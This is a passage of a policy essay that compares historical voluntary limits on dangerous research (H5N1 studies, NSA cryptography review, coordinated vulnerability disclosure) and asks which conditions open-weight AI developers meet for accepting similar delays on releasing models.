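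In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. The pause covered research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with live strains that already spread between ferrets (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). It didn't cover publication. In March, the board changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. The journals published both in full while the pause was still in force.

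The pause ended up lasting a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had dealt with the safety issues. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, who called this "premature and irresponsible" because no one independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, thought the research was worth doing but worried that the details would reach terrorists or careless laboratories.

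The researchers couldn't restart all their work on their own authority. Kawaoka had to wait because the NIH funded his work, while Fouchier could resume only the part of his that had other funding. In February 2013, the US government set seven conditions for funding such experiments, including that the virus could also have evolved naturally.

In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, with exceptions for urgent work. The funding pause lasted until December 2017. Fouchier and Kawaoka had accepted an earlier pause that they could end themselves, but by 2014 both belonged to a group that defended such research as safe and essential. Researchers who accept a voluntary pause shouldn't be assumed to consent to a longer one that someone else controls. Epstein notes that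 even the 2024 version of the American rules covers only research that the government funds.

### Cryptography: review by the National Security Agency

Unlike Berg, who feared what his own experiments might do, academic cryptographers in the 1970s were mostly unworried about their research. But the National Security Agency (NSA) feared that publishing it would help foreign governments protect their messages or break American codes.

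Relations between cryptography researchers and the US government began badly. In 1977, an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that papers at its conference might break export law. The conference went ahead. The following year, the Patent Office ordered the computer scientist George Davida not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, and told him he could go to prison for two years if he did. It withdrew the order after protests.

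In 1980, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its members were the NSA's general counsel and eight people from academia. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it expected more cooperation with a voluntary scheme.

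In 1981, the group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with the NSA's director choosing two members and the president's science adviser three. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the NSA's advice.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He found it hard to separate basic research from knowledge about actual code systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. He thought the NSA should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that an advisory panel to the National Science Foundation also called the scheme unnecessary and likely to damage research.

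Uptake was moderate. Landau counted 35 submitted papers after about two years, and Wallerstein counted about 46. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so even the lower count suggests that authors submitted at least a sixth of their papers. Some of these would have reached the NSA anyway, since MIT already routinely sent it cryptography research. The main professional society for computer scientists encouraged authors to submit papers but didn't ask whether they had.

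The NSA raised concerns about only two papers, and Landau describes the changes it suggested as minor. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

This is good evidence that researchers will let a government agency read their papers, but weak evidence that they would let it block publication. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough could be published before the agency finished reviewing it. The field's later fight against export controls suggests that many researchers would have refused a serious request not to publish.

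### Software security: yes to a delay, no to a licence

Throughout the 1990s, researchers who found software flaws argued about whether to publish them at once. Publishing warned users and embarrassed slow companies, but it also helped attackers. If researchers told only the company, it could ignore the flaw for years.

Most security researchers now report a flaw privately to the company that makes the software and publish it later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a standard delay of 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero usually allows 90. The deadline also puts pressure on the company to fix the flaw. In January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, because the 90 days were up. Microsoft complained that this put its customers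 at risk.

Not everyone follows the norm. A researcher can sell a flaw to a broker, who may sell it on to a government. In 2015 a broker called Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into iPhones. Companies also pay for private reports, though usually much less. The norm is still useful because each flaw is separate, so selling one does not undo the repair of others.

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence to export tools and technology related to "intrusion software". It was carrying out a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls. The member countries wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, an aim that many security researchers shared.

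But the proposal could have affected ordinary defensive work. Researchers feared they would need a licence to explain to a foreign company how an attacker could exploit its software, or to discuss an attack with a colleague abroad. Google said it might need thousands of licences. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and soon agreed to rewrite the rule. In 2017, the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and the handling of security incidents, and the United States issued a much narrower rule in 2021.

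Coordinated disclosure delays the sharing of dangerous information, as the proposed rule would have. With coordinated disclosure, the researcher decides when to publish, the delay ends on a known date, and the person who can fix the flaw gets the information first. Under the proposed rule, an official would have decided, and the person who needed to fix the flaw might have had to wait. Security researchers did accept some limits, although the 2015 comments alone could suggest otherwise.

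### Is it enough for peers to write the rules?

| Limit and result | Who proposed it | Temporary? | What members gained | Could funders or journals enforce it? | How many had to agree | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939: failed | Szilard and other refugees | No end date | Less risk of a German bomb | Journals could delay papers | A few laboratories in several countries | Slight: hopes of nuclear power |
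| Fission, 1940: held | Breit | Until publication was safe | The same, plus credit later | Yes, journals | American editors and authors | Hardly any |
| Genetic engineering, 1974–76: held | Leading researchers | Pause of 7 months, then adjustable rules | Safer work, less risk of a harsh law | Yes, funders | Nearly everyone in a new field | Little |
| H5N1, 2012–13: held | The researchers themselves | 60 days, extended to a year | Time to defend the research | Yes, funders | About 40 researchers | Little |
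| Cryptography review, 1981: held but rarely tested | A mostly academic group, after pressure from the NSA | Two-year trial, then continued | No compulsory review | Not in practice | A few dozen researchers | Growing |
| Vulnerability disclosure: mostly holds | Researchers and companies | Often 45 or 90 days | Credit, safer software, sometimes money | Companies can withhold payment | Each finder separately | Strong |
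| Intrusion-software rule, 2015: withdrawn | Governments | No | Very little | No, the law would have | Nobody, since it was compulsory | Strong |

Communities don't always accept limits that their own members write. Peers wrote Szilard's plan, which failed, and the Lerna developers wrote their own licence clause and removed it within about a day. Still, community members wrote most of the limits that held, which agrees with Tyler's finding that people respect authorities they think have treated them fairly.

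Gene editing is another example. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Nearly all other scientists had kept to the limit, but that did not prevent the births.

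Whether a limit holds seems to depend at least as much on how many people can ruin it as on who wrote it. Joliot alone could undo the 1939 secrecy plan by publishing, because the others would then be withholding results that were already public. A researcher who sells a software flaw does much less damage to the norm in that field. Outside help also made a difference, since Breit had the journals' cooperation and the NIH controlled research funding. Most of the limits that held were temporary or required researchers to give up very little.

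Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the war makes the 1940 case especially hard to compare with the others. Still, only vulnerability disclosure has lasted long despite strong commercial demand.

### Which conditions open-model developers meet

Open-model developers clearly meet one condition, at least before they release a model, because only a few companies can train an open-weight model near the frontier. There are probably fewer of them than there were laboratories that had to stop work in 1974. But they compete with each other, so each has even more reason than Joliot to suspect that someone else will publish first. A conditional promise like DeepSeek's avoids the need for trust, but it lasts only until a rival publishes something as strong.

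It would also be hard to compensate developers for waiting. Breit could offer physicists credit later because a 1941 paper on plutonium was still worth printing in 1946, but a five-year-old model would be nearly worthless. A developer that waited even a few months could miss out on most of the attention and customers it hoped to gain by publishing.

Nobody has the power over these developers that the NIH had over geneticists. Governments could attach conditions to funding for academic models such as BLOOM, but private companies pay for most models near the frontier. Hugging Face could check models before hosting them, much as journals sent papers to Breit. But physicists needed the journals for recognition, while developers can publish weights elsewhere.

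Volunteers who modify models meet the fewest of the conditions for accepting limits on their work, since these volunteers are numerous and few depend on a funder. An agreement among the companies that train the models wouldn't need the volunteers' consent, as long as it applied before the weights were released.

Developers also disagree about the danger. Lawrence changed his mind about censorship while France was falling, and Berg's colleagues at least agreed that nobody knew how risky their experiments were. Many supporters of open weights think withholding models is the greater risk. Tencent and the other developers that became more cautious in 2026 did so separately.

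The compromises proposed in 2026 that most resemble coordinated disclosure seem easiest for open-source developers to accept. A developer could give software maintainers early access to a new model and then publish the weights on a fixed date. Z.ai did something similar when it warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3. The delay would have to be short, because a rival could easily publish a better model during a 90-day wait.

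Such a delay would give people time to repair software, but it would do very little to reduce the danger from a model that could help someone make a pathogen. To address that danger, developers would need something more like the 1974 moratorium, with no fixed end date and nearly everyone taking part.
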